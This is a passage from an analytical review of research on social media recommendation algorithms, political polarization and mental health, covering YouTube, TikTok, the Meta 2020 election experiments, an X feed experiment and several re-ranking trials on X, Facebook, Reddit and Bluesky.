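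Most of the evidence against rabbit holes dates from after these changes. If Tufekci was right about YouTube in 2018, later researchers could still have found nothing because the company had since fixed the problem. Nobody can rerun the old system to check. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' browsing records cover the earlier years, and they make it unlikely that YouTube was sending large numbers of people to the far right even then. But the records show only what people watched, so they can't show how often YouTube recommended extreme videos to people who ignored them.

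Averages can also hide harm to a small group of viewers. In Chen and colleagues' study, 0.6 percent of the 1,181 participants, or about seven people, accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on extremist channels. The same proportion of Liu and colleagues' participants would be about 53 people across four experiments, far too few to detect an effect on that group alone. A recommender that radicalized one viewer in 10,000 would look harmless in every study so far, but it would radicalize 10,000 people in an audience of 100 million.

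### Short videos and phones

The browsing studies recorded people on desktop computers, but much viewing now happens on phones, where YouTube Shorts and TikTok play one short video after another. Watching the next one takes a swipe at most, so the difference between a bot that accepts every recommendation and a person who chooses may be smaller on those feeds.

Recent audits of these feeds have only begun to test the radicalization claim. Cakmak and Agarwal (2025), in *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations*, followed chains of recommended Shorts using captions generated from still images. The subject drifted along the chains, and the drift differed between political and general topics. A shift from an election to cooking would also count as drift, so the finding doesn't show that the recommendations moved toward extremism.

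*Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) first used test accounts that passively watched large numbers of partisan election videos, but this was not enough to make TikTok's recommendations noticeably political. This goes against the idea that a few idle minutes on one side's videos will fill a feed with them. It may also mean that TikTok responds mainly to behaviour that bots imitate badly, such as lingering on one video and skipping another.

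*Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025) looked for extremist posts in the TikTok feeds of invented right-wing users in Germany, the Netherlands and Britain. The accounts had first followed right-wing parties and conservative news outlets, so the study can show what TikTok offers people who already lean right, but not whether it would lead anyone else in that direction. Findings about TikTok may also date quickly. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) cites an earlier paper whose title refers to the "poor reproducibility and short-term validity" of audits of the app.

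The last part of the claim, that months of recommended extremist videos change the views of susceptible people, is the least tested. *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes*, a review covering all kinds of media, found only 12 effect sizes from experiments that exposed people to material thought to radicalize them. Researchers could not reasonably assign vulnerable people to watch white supremacist videos for a year, so better evidence would probably have to come from YouTube's records of what it recommended, linked to surveys of the same viewers over several years.

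## Experiments that switch the feed algorithm off or on

In 2020, a team working with Meta switched ranking off for some Facebook and Instagram users and found no measurable change in their political attitudes. In 2023, an independent team switched ranking off for some X users and on for others. Switching it on changed users' opinions, but switching it off had little effect, as in the Meta study.

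### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Seventeen academics, led by Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University, designed the 2020 experiments with Meta's researchers. They recruited participants with survey invitations at the top of people's feeds. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), about 14.6 million people saw the invitation on Facebook and 1.3 percent agreed to take part.

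In the main experiment, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a random group of users to a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020, while the rest kept the normal ranking (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). The sample included about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

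Participants spent less time on the platforms when their feeds weren't ranked. They were already heavy users, and those who kept the ranked feed spent 73 percent more time per day than the average American monthly user. Those on the chronological feed spent 37 percent more, or about a fifth less than the ranked group. Some people in the chronological group spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead.

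The posts they saw changed too. The table's figures come from the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). The changes are relative; for example, content from untrustworthy sources rose from 2.6 percent of the Facebook feed to about 4.4 percent.

| Type of post | Average share of Facebook feed | Change on chronological feed | Average share of Instagram feed | Change on chronological feed |
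| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

Facebook's ranking therefore showed users more uncivil content, much as Twitter's did in the audits, but it also showed them less content from untrustworthy sources, which critics of ranking would not have expected.

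The researchers had predicted that a chronological feed would reduce polarization, but it had no significant effect on affective polarization, disagreement over policy, political knowledge or turnout. One possible reason is that the changes in content offset each other. If rude posts and misleading posts both make people dislike the other party, a feed with fewer rude posts and more misleading ones might leave that dislike unchanged. The experiment can't test this because it made all these changes at once.

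Two related experiments on Facebook each changed one thing over the same three months. One removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a random part of another 23,000 users. This cut the political news they saw by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6 percent. Polarization did not change significantly, but these users knew less about the news. Andrew Guess, who also led this study, explained that more reshared content comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. Reshares therefore kept people informed even though they also carried misinformation, as Facebook's own staff had complained.

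*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports the other experiment, which tested the effects of echo chambers in a study of 23,377 users. For a random group of them, the researchers pushed down everything from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. Such sources supplied 53.7 percent of what the comparison group saw and 36.2 percent of what the treated group saw. Sources with no clear leaning, rather than political opponents, filled much of the gap. When treated users did see a like-minded post, they were more likely to engage with it than before.

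None of the eight main measures of political attitudes changed detectably. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 s.d. or more on any of them, and seven of the eight estimates were no larger than 0.03 s.d. They also found no effects in the particular groups they examined, such as people with strong views or little digital experience. These estimates are very precise for social science, and they are strong evidence against the idea that showing people fewer posts from their own side for a few months will moderate their political attitudes.

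### What Meta and the academics made of it

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the experiments added to research showing "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful 'affective' polarization".

The word "alone" makes this claim easy to defend but not very interesting. In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, an interview with Hendrix (2023), Michael Wagner pointed out that nobody serious thinks social media is the only cause of polarization. American polarization had been rising and falling for two centuries before Facebook. Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, spent more than 500 hours observing the project as its independent rapporteur. He also said that the journal Science, which published three of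 the first four papers, was right to object to Clegg's reading.

The academics were more careful. Stroud and Tucker said that changing the algorithm for a few months was unlikely to change people's political attitudes, but added, "What we don't know is why." Perhaps the trial was too short, the platforms had been around too long, or people also got their politics from other places. Brendan Nyhan concluded, according to Just Security, that some proposed fixes may be less promising than people had hoped.

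The academics also disagreed about whether the partnership with Meta was a good idea. Meta paid for the research but did not pay the academics. It could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and it could not block results. The academic lead authors had the final say over the text. Guess called this a successful model. Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but thought the arrangement should not be copied, because the academics had only "independence by permission".

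Wagner's examples are mostly about the choice of research questions. Meta would not let the academics invent and test new ways of ranking. The academics never had individual users' raw data on their own computers, and Meta refused one team's request for individual data on who follows whom. Meta's researchers had told Wagner that the platform experiments were the least likely to show large effects, and they recommended finishing those first. That may have been strategy, but those experiments were also the quickest to analyse. None of this is a reason to doubt the numbers, but it helps explain why the first big batch of results was so convenient for Meta.

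### The feed that changed during the experiment

A more awkward problem is that Meta altered the ranked feed used as the comparison. Around the election, it made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking, intended to reduce the visibility of news from untrustworthy sources. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes.

In a letter responding to the study, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) estimated how much this mattered. Using separate data from Meta on views of news links, they found that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 percent after election day and stayed lower until early March 2021. Part of the protection that Facebook's ranking gave against misinformation was temporary, but readers of the original paper could easily have concluded that it was normal.

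Guess and colleagues had found 40.9 percent less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one (the 68.8 percent increase in the table is the same gap, measured relative to the ranked feed). If the emergency changes caused the whole 24 percent drop, applied throughout the experiment and did not affect the chronological feed, ordinary ranking would have shown about 22 percent less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. If the changes applied only from election day, 40 days into the experiment, the figure would be about 32 percent. Ordinary ranking therefore probably still reduced untrustworthy content, but by less than the 40.9 percent in the paper.

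This calculation is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues also say that a surge of election misinformation may have hidden a larger drop. Nobody outside Meta knows exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect.

Guess and colleagues did acknowledge in the paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. That caveat was fair, but readers could not have learned from it that the ranking system in the study changed halfway through.

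The letter did not re-estimate the effects on attitudes. But if ordinary ranking makes people more hostile, comparing the chronological feed with a temporarily cleaned-up ranking would tend to hide that effect. The comparison groups in the reshare and like-minded experiments were on Facebook in the same weeks, so those experiments probably have the same problem.

### Switching the algorithm on

Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment on X in the summer of 2023 without the company's involvement. X let its users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one, so the researchers could pay people to use one or the other. They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov and assigned each to a feed at random. After about seven weeks, 4,965 of them completed the final survey.

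Before the experiment, 76 percent of participants used X's default algorithmic feed and 24 percent used the chronological one. Because the researchers assigned feeds at random, they could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on for people who had started without it and of turning it off for people who had started with it. In each group, they compared those who switched with those who stayed. The Meta experiment had tested only the effect of turning the algorithm off.

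Switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also moved an index of all the questions about policy and current news by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off moved the same index by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed on algorithm | Switched off |
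| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Priorities typical of Republicans | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Think investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Do not view Ukraine's president positively | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Follow conservative accounts | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

The people who stayed on the chronological feed differ from the other groups in every row. Seven weeks on the algorithm brought the second group roughly to where long-standing users of the algorithm already were, and taking the algorithm away from those users left them there. This is what one would expect if the algorithm had shifted people's views earlier and the shift had lasted. It doesn't prove it, because people chose their original feed, and only the comparisons between the first two columns and between the last two are randomized. The resemblance between the second and third columns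 could be a coincidence.

A small sample doesn't explain the null result for switching the algorithm off. That part of the experiment had 3,759 people, three times as many as the other part, and the published figures imply that this was enough to detect a shift back of much less than 0.12 s.d.

The algorithm changed some of what people thought about the news, but it did not measurably change their partisanship, their feelings about the other party (affective polarization) or their well-being in either direction. This matters for the public argument because the usual complaint about these feeds is that they make people hate each other, not that they make them more worried about inflation and immigration. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party feelings may be too rigid to shift in seven weeks. However, trials that re-rank particular kinds of hostile posts have shifted them, as the next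 section describes.

### Why the effect might outlast the algorithm

The proposed explanation is that the algorithm introduces people to accounts, and they go on following those accounts after the algorithm has gone.

The researchers first recorded what X was promoting, using a browser extension that saved the top 100 posts from both a participant's algorithmic feed and their chronological one. The algorithmic feed contained 58 percent fewer posts from news organizations than the chronological feed and 27 percent more from political activists. It also contained about 20 percent more conservative posts and about 3 percent more liberal ones.

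After the experiment, people who had switched the algorithm on were more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of conservative activists. As a result, even their chronological feeds contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who had switched the algorithm off showed no significant change in the kinds of accounts they followed, and they still followed any accounts the algorithm had led them to add.

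If Facebook worked the same way, people switched to a chronological feed in the 2020 experiment would have lost the ranking but kept the pages and groups it had helped them find. According to Facebook's own 2016 presentation, its recommendation tools were responsible for most joins to extremist groups. This would also fit the hint of a political effect in Meta's 2020 deactivation study, since people who leave the platform stop seeing those pages and groups altogether. But no one has shown that this happened in the Meta experiment. Facebook's 2020 feed also relied more on accounts that people already followed than X's 2023 feed did, so it may have had fewer chances to introduce them to new ones.

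The explanation for X also has gaps. The experiment randomized which feed people saw but not which accounts they followed, so some people may have followed conservative accounts because their opinions had already shifted. The data on followed accounts also come from only 556 of the people who began on the chronological feed. No participant had the algorithm switched on and then off again, which would have tested whether the effect lasts in the same person, so the claim that it lasts rests on comparing two different kinds of user.

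The main worry is that people who began on the chronological feed differed from those who began on the algorithmic one. There were only 1,206 of them, of whom 580 switched and 626 stayed. They had deliberately avoided the default, and they were slightly older, more educated and more interested in news than the others. Gauthier and colleagues still found the asymmetry after reweighting the two starting groups to resemble each other. But they acknowledge that reweighting can't correct for traits they did not measure, such as a desire for control, which might affect both which feed someone picks and how they react to a new one.

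The paper's term for this, "initial exposure", is also a stretch. Twitter made ranking its default in 2016, so many of these people had probably used the algorithmic feed before and left it. If anything, that makes it more surprising that seven weeks had an effect.

The result may not apply far beyond X in 2023. Most of the effect came from Republicans and independents, while Democrats barely changed. Participants answered the questions about Trump during a summer when prosecutors were pursuing him. Most participants self-reported whether they had stuck to their assigned feed, although their rate (85 percent) was similar to the 89 percent that the researchers observed directly in people with the extension. X could also have changed its ranking during the seven weeks without telling anyone, as Meta did.

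The experiment also doesn't show why the feed leaned to the right. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, thought that the algorithm was promoting whatever was most engaging, which on X at the time was conservative content. Consistent with this, posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological one. But the experiment tested X's feed as a whole, so it can't separate the effect of ranking by engagement from the effect of anything X's owner may have added. If Quattrociocchi is right, the same kind of ranking could push people leftward on a platform where the most engaging accounts are on the left.

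### What switching off can and can't test

Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, use the language app Duolingo to explain the problem with trials that take something away. Suppose researchers paid long-time users to stop using the app for a week and then tested their Spanish. They would have forgotten almost nothing, but this wouldn't mean the app had taught them nothing, because people don't unlearn a language as soon as the lessons stop. The technical term is hysteresis, which means that a system's state depends on its history, so removing a cause may not undo its effect.

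A short trial could miss even an effect that wears off completely. If ten years of ranked feeds had lowered everyone's rating of the other party by 5 points on the feeling thermometer, and the rating recovered at the same speed without ranking, three months would bring back an eighth of a point. With a standard deviation of 20 points, that is about 0.006 s.d. The like-minded experiment was unusually precise, but the smallest effect on affective polarization it could reliably detect was 0.019 s.d. It would therefore have missed a 5-point drop across a whole country, which would be serious.

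A null result from switching the algorithm off is compatible with a large past effect, but it would look the same if ranking had never had any effect. Critics of the platforms tend to overlook this. No experiment of this kind could refute the claim that the damage is already done, so that claim needs other evidence. The X experiment provides some for opinions about policy and the news, but none for affective polarization, since people who switched the algorithm on did not come to dislike the other party any more than those who kept it off.

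Nyhan and colleagues tested for lasting effects of past exposure by checking whether people who had been on Facebook longer responded differently, and found no difference. This result does not rule out a permanent effect from years of use. Three months of different posts would not remove such an effect from old users or new ones, so both groups would show no change.

Spillovers are a further problem. Participants who moved to a chronological feed still had friends on ranked feeds, who chose what to share from what the algorithm showed them. Effects that pass between people can be much larger than direct effects. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Facebook let users announce that they had voted and see how many others had. It produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through the users' friends. The same ratio may not apply to hostility,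 because that experiment measured turnout.

Simulation is one way to study how a chronological feed would affect a whole country, since there is no identical country to use for comparison. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) models how Italian Twitter users retweeted politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022. In every month simulated, when all users had a chronological feed, they spread their attention over more accounts, and the audiences of different political camps overlapped more. The model takes what politicians and news outlets posted as given, so it leaves out any change in how they would write for a different feed. It also does not measure whether people with more varied feeds would like each other better.

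A stronger experiment would assign people to a feed from their first day on a platform, before the algorithm influences whom they follow. Nyhan and colleagues recommend studies of new users and longer trials. Researchers could also assign whole clusters of friends to the same feed, which would capture some of the spillovers. The obstacle to stronger experiments is partly ethical. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it because they did not want to risk polarizing their participants, and they acknowledge that an increase might have had a larger effect. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, switching the algorithm on raised fewer ethical concerns because most users already had it on.

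## Experiments that change what the algorithm promotes

Switching a feed from ranked to chronological changes its tone, sources and share of politics all at once, so researchers can't tell which change matters. Four recent trials were more selective. Three changed which posts people saw on platforms they already used, and the fourth compared three ranking algorithms that the researchers wrote themselves.

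### Changing a feed without the platform's consent

A browser extension is a small program that people add to their web browser and that can alter the pages they visit. When a participant opens X, the extension intercepts the list of posts X has sent and passes their text to the researchers' server. Software there scores each post, for instance for hostility, and reorders the list. The extension then displays the new list as if it had come from X. Researchers need the participant's consent but not the company's, so they can test their own rankings, which Meta did not allow in 2020.

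Browser extensions work on desktop computers but not in phone apps, where most people use social media. They also start from the posts that the platform's ranking has supplied. Scoring posts takes time, so researchers have to delay the comparison group's feed equally, or the wait could explain a difference between the groups.

Researchers don't need such a workaround on Bluesky, a smaller platform that resembles Twitter. Bluesky publishes every public post in real time and lets outsiders write feeds that users can choose as their default. Researchers can therefore design the whole ranking and know exactly how it works.

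### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to change how much political hostility people saw on X. *Science* published their paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, under another title in 2025. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including animosity toward the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four counted as hostile, and these made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

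The 1,256 people who completed the study were American Democrats and Republicans, recruited in July and August 2024. The extension left their feeds unchanged for three days, then altered them for the next seven. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a random group. In a parallel experiment, with 529 people, it inserted extra hostile posts from the user's own political side, taken from other participants' feeds.

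People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on the feeling thermometer than their comparison group did (95 percent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder than theirs did (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues equate each change to at least three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their time on X, so few could have been tailoring their answers to what they thought the researchers wanted.

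Both confidence intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be tiny or nearly twice as large as the estimates. Opposite changes moved two separate groups in opposite directions, which is reassuring. But the effects were about the same size, even though one experiment cut exposure to hostile posts by 91 percent and the other increased it by only 23 percent. Adding hostile posts may affect people more than removing them, or the estimates may be too imprecise to compare.

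The extension also placed short surveys in the feed. In these surveys, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more reported about 5 points more. Sadness changed in the same way. Neither emotion differed in the survey after the experiment. The change in feelings about the other party was still present the day after the trial ended, but nobody measured it after that.

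### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues ran a larger and longer trial from September 2024 to February 2025, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026). They held a competition for new ranking algorithms, chose three entries and added two of their own. A browser extension applied the algorithms to Facebook, X and Reddit. The analysis covers 9,386 people who kept the extension installed for at least a week, including a comparison group of 2,729 who saw the platforms' normal ranking.

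Most of the designs draw on bridging-based ranking, which promotes posts that people on opposing sides would value. If 80 percent of Democrats and 10 percent of Republicans would like one post, and 40 percent of each party would like another, an engagement-based ranking shows a Democrat the first post because she is twice as likely to like it. A bridging-based ranking could instead score each post by its approval in whichever party likes it less, so the second post would win, 40 percent to 10. Other versions promote posts with language that tends to ease conflict, regardless of who wrote them.

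| Ranking | What it did | Effect on affective polarization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on people's identity | −0.042 s.d. |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Recommended posts in which liberals or conservatives take unexpected positions | Not significant |
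| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected average Republicans and Democrats both to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news on topics that interested the user, from 95 credible outlets of varied politics | −0.044 s.d. |
| All five together | | −0.027 s.d. |

The measure of polarization combined thermometer ratings with how comfortable people were having friends in each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues note that this gap has widened by about 0.6 points a year over four decades, so the change would undo about two and a half years of that widening. They also compare their 1.5 points with Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1, but the latter figure is only for warmth toward the other party. In Stray and colleagues' larger trial, part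 of the change came from people cooling toward their own party, so they warmed toward the other party by less than 1.5 points.

Participants also became slightly more trusting of people in general. The trial found no effect on well-being, empathy with the other side or support for partisan violence. Knowledge of the news didn't improve either, even among people whose feeds contained more news. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's own account of the project, reports that questions placed in the feeds showed no effects. Piccardi and colleagues' in-feed questions about the other party had shown effects at least as large as those in their final survey.

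The evidence for the drop in polarization is fairly weak. Polarization was one of ten main outcomes, and the drop passed the usual 5 percent threshold, which chance alone would pass once in twenty tries. The team is encouraged that all five rankings appeared to reduce polarization. But all five were compared with the same group of 2,729 people, so if that group happened to become more polarized for unrelated reasons, every ranking would look effective. The trial also had too few people to tell which ranking worked best.

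### An engagement ranking built from scratch

Brady and ten colleagues tested an engagement-based ranking itself in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Nature, 2026). They randomly assigned 2,000 American Bluesky users to an engagement feed, a chronological feed or a "diversified extremity" feed for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. The engagement feed drew on Bluesky's most popular posts of the past day and week and favoured those that resembled posts the user had engaged with before. The diversified feed started from the engagement ranking, then moved constructive political posts up and moved political posts down if they were toxic or came from someone who had posted more than five times that day.

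Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that moral outrage and political content were about 37 percent more common in the engagement feed than in the chronological one before the election and nearly 80 percent more common after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) puts the increase in political posts after the election at 57.3 percent, so the nearly 80 percent figure may apply only to outrage. Either way, this is good evidence that a fairly simple engagement ranking promotes outrage even when nobody intends it to. However, the researchers' ranking is much cruder than Facebook's or X's, and Bluesky's users lean left.

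People on the engagement feed came to think that their network was more hostile to the other party. According to Kellogg Insight, they also thought their network was less tolerant of toxic posts than it was. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Brady suggests that toxic posts attract visible objections, which readers take as a sign of general disapproval.

The trial detected no change in participants' own posting, liking or sharing. In replies to the referees, which the journal published with their reports, Brady explains that the data rule out only falls in engagement of more than about 50 to 70 percent, or rises of more than about 100 to 175 percent, depending on the type of content. The trial might therefore have missed an effect even if the engagement feed made people 50 percent more likely to share moralized posts.

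The trial was also not designed to measure whether the feeds made people dislike the other party more. The researchers dropped that as a main outcome after referees warned that the sample was too small. According to one referee's summary of a draft, people on the chronological feed felt less animosity, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis.

The diversified feed contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed. Kellogg Insight says this happened even though the algorithm was not specifically told to moderate content. But the scoring formula in the paper's supplement penalizes posts with a high probability of being toxic, which explains part of the result. The diversified feed also contained less constructive content than the engagement feed, although it was supposed to promote such content. About 10 percent of the posts that the software labelled constructive also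 expressed moral outrage, which the engagement feed favoured. Heavy posters, whose reach the diversified feed limited, also wrote more constructive posts than other people did.

*Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* describes four studies of simulated feeds, with 7,295 participants. In these studies, a bridging algorithm reduced divisive content but led people to underestimate how common some of it was.

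### From hostile posts to the ranking itself

Of the four trials, only Brady's compared an engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed, and its main results are about what people saw and what they believed about others. The trials by Piccardi and Stray show that certain posts change how people feel about the other party, regardless of why those posts appear. Blaming engagement-based ranking for polarization on this evidence also requires showing that it shows people more of the harmful posts.

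In Milli and colleagues' audit, hostility to the other side was about a fifth more common among the political tweets that Twitter's ranking chose than among those in the chronological feed. Piccardi and colleagues added a similar amount, 23 percent, in their experiment on the same platform. If the two kinds of hostility are comparable, Twitter's ranking could have been lowering users' warmth toward their political opponents by a degree or two on a feeling thermometer.

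Yet when Gauthier and colleagues switched X's algorithm on for seven weeks, users' feelings about the other party didn't change. Sample size is a better explanation than the algorithm's good and bad effects cancelling out. If this half of the experiment measured party feelings no more precisely than political opinions, it would have missed an effect as small as those in Stray and colleagues' trial. The algorithm also showed people far fewer posts from news organizations. Adding news reduced polarization in Stray and colleagues' trial, so on that evidence this change, too, should have made people more hostile.

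It is also unclear how engagement-based ranking comes to favour hostile posts. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than milder ones. If that is generally true, the ranking spreads hostility mainly by promoting political posts, and a platform could reduce hostility by showing fewer of them, though people who want the news would see less of it.

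### What a less hostile feed costs the platform

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, visits, likes or reposts, and concluded that any effect would probably be small, but their figures don't establish that. In the experiment that reduced hostile posts, participants reposted 0.46 percent of what they viewed, compared with 0.74 percent in the comparison group. In the experiment that added hostile posts, the rate was 1.07 percent, compared with 0.52 percent in the comparison group. These gaps could be chance, but if they are real, they are large enough to matter to a company.

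Stray and colleagues, who could measure time more precisely, found that on average their rankings reduced daily use of Facebook by 22 seconds and Reddit by 12 seconds, but increased use of X by 19 seconds. The team doesn't know why X was different. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, speculates that X had become so infuriating that people found the altered feed a respite and used it more. Diverse Approval, the ranking closest to the bridging example above, instead reduced time on X and had no significant effect on the other two platforms.

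The rise in engagement on X contradicts the common assumption that any change to an engagement-based feed must reduce engagement. But it doesn't show that less hostile content is generally good for business. Stray and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment in which toxic content increased engagement.

In Stray and colleagues' trial, users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (by 0.038 s.d.). The decline was largest with Add News (0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (0.064). Both inserted posts from accounts that users didn't follow, which may have displaced posts they valued. The ranking that moved civil posts up and toxic ones down reduced polarization about as much as Add News did, with no significant decline in users' reported experiences. It looks like the best candidate for a platform to try, although the differences between the rankings could be due to chance.

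After the election, people with the diversified feed on Bluesky reported enjoying the platform more than people with the engagement feed did. The two groups logged in about equally often, but we can learn little from that because the study required everyone to log in twice a day.

### Would the effects grow if a whole platform changed?

Stray and colleagues expect an effect larger than 0.03 standard deviations if a platform adopted such a ranking for all its users. They reason that the ranking would also cover phones, users would share less hostile material, and politicians and journalists would have a reason to write differently.

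If the effect is proportional to the share of the feed that changes, covering phones as well would roughly triple it at most. The trial was open only to people who said that at least 30 percent of their social media use was on a desktop computer. For someone at that minimum, the effect would rise from 0.027 to 0.09 s.d. For someone who already did half their scrolling on a desktop, it would double.

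The other two gains are spillovers, which the trial couldn't measure. Political parties' complaints to Facebook after 2018 suggest that writers respond to ranking. But Brady's participants didn't noticeably change what they posted or shared when their feeds changed, which is weak evidence against a large effect spreading from user to user.

Writers would also adapt to a bridging ranking in ways its designers didn't want. Stray and colleagues had to discard a classifier meant to detect nuance because it mostly detected long comments. If a platform had used it, people would soon have learned to get their comments ranked higher by making them longer, even when the comments were insults.

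The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team also says that the effects of a permanent change could compound over time. But they argue in their paper that people had probably finished adjusting by the end of the trial, which gives some reason to doubt that the effects would compound for individual users. Although the trial ran for six months, the last survey took place in January, three to four and a half months after people's feeds changed. If the effect on each person had levelled off by then, any further growth would have to come from other people behaving differently.

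The people who stayed in these trials may not be typical. More than 17,000 people installed Stray and colleagues' extension, 9,386 kept it for a week, and 3,739 answered the final survey. Dropout was similar in the treated and comparison groups, so it probably didn't create the effect. But people willing to keep a research extension for months might react differently from those who removed it within days.

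### Hiding toxic posts worsened mental health

In the simplest account of how ranking harms mental health, engagement-based ranking first shows people more hostile posts, and those posts then make them anxious and depressed. The Bluesky trial supports the first step. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) found that people's mental health got worse when toxic posts were removed, which is evidence against the second.

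One experiment used a browser extension to hide posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit if software predicted that at least a third of readers would call them toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or likely to drive people out of a conversation. This cut the toxic share of what people saw from 7.75 percent to almost nothing. Some of the comparison group had nothing hidden, and the rest had a similar number of posts hidden at random. The six-week trial ran twice, during the 2024 election campaign and in mid-2025.

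Participants answered standard questionnaires on anxiety and depression before and after the intervention. Hiding toxic content raised symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations on a combined index. Anxiety rose by 0.7 points on a 21-point scale and depression by about 1 point on a 27-point scale. Hiding posts at random made no significant difference, so the loss of posts in general doesn't explain the result. The two runs of the trial gave similar estimates, and symptoms were still higher six weeks after the main survey.

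The researchers attribute the increase in symptoms to loneliness, which rose by 0.34 s.d. Even a rude argument shows that other people are present and what they care about. Symptoms increased more among people whose feeds contained more posts from personal acquaintances, and the increase was close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where discussions are organized by topic. Most of the hidden political posts whose side could be identified came from the user's own side, so a participant may have stopped seeing friends angrily defend something she also believed in. This explanation is plausible but less certain than the main result, because the loneliness estimate comes only from the second run and the trial did not randomize how many friends people had in their feeds.

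There are reasons to doubt the size of the effect. The analysis includes 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled, and the margin of error runs from about 0.05 to 0.25 s.d. Small trials that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues report that the share of people with at least moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression rose by 12 percentage points, from 31 percent. If scores had followed a bell curve and everyone had shifted by 0.15 s.d., the rise would have been between 5 and 6 points. The larger reported rise could mean that many participants were close to the cutoff, or it could be noise.

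Stray and colleagues' much larger trial, which shared three researchers with this one, found no effect on well-being from its five rankings combined. Only one of those rankings targeted toxic posts, and it moved them down instead of hiding them, so the two results are compatible. But the larger trial provides no evidence that making feeds more civil generally harms or helps people.

Piccardi and colleagues' results don't fit either step of the simple account very well. Seeing fewer hostile posts made their participants less angry and sad while they scrolled, but the difference had disappeared by the final survey. In Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' trial, anger hardly changed over six weeks, while symptoms of depression and anxiety rose. Milli and colleagues' audit measured how posts make people feel in the moment, which may therefore be a poor guide to how months of such posts affect mental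 health.

These results don't show that engagement-based ranking is harmless. Hiding every toxic post, including those from friends, is a much bigger change than removing only the extra ones that ranking adds, which may come mostly from strangers. The participants were also adults, with an average age of 41, who were used to their existing feeds. A feed could harm a 14-year-old girl in ways that a filter for rude language wouldn't prevent, such as by keeping her up at night or showing her endless pictures of other girls' bodies.

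## Experiments and natural experiments on access to social media

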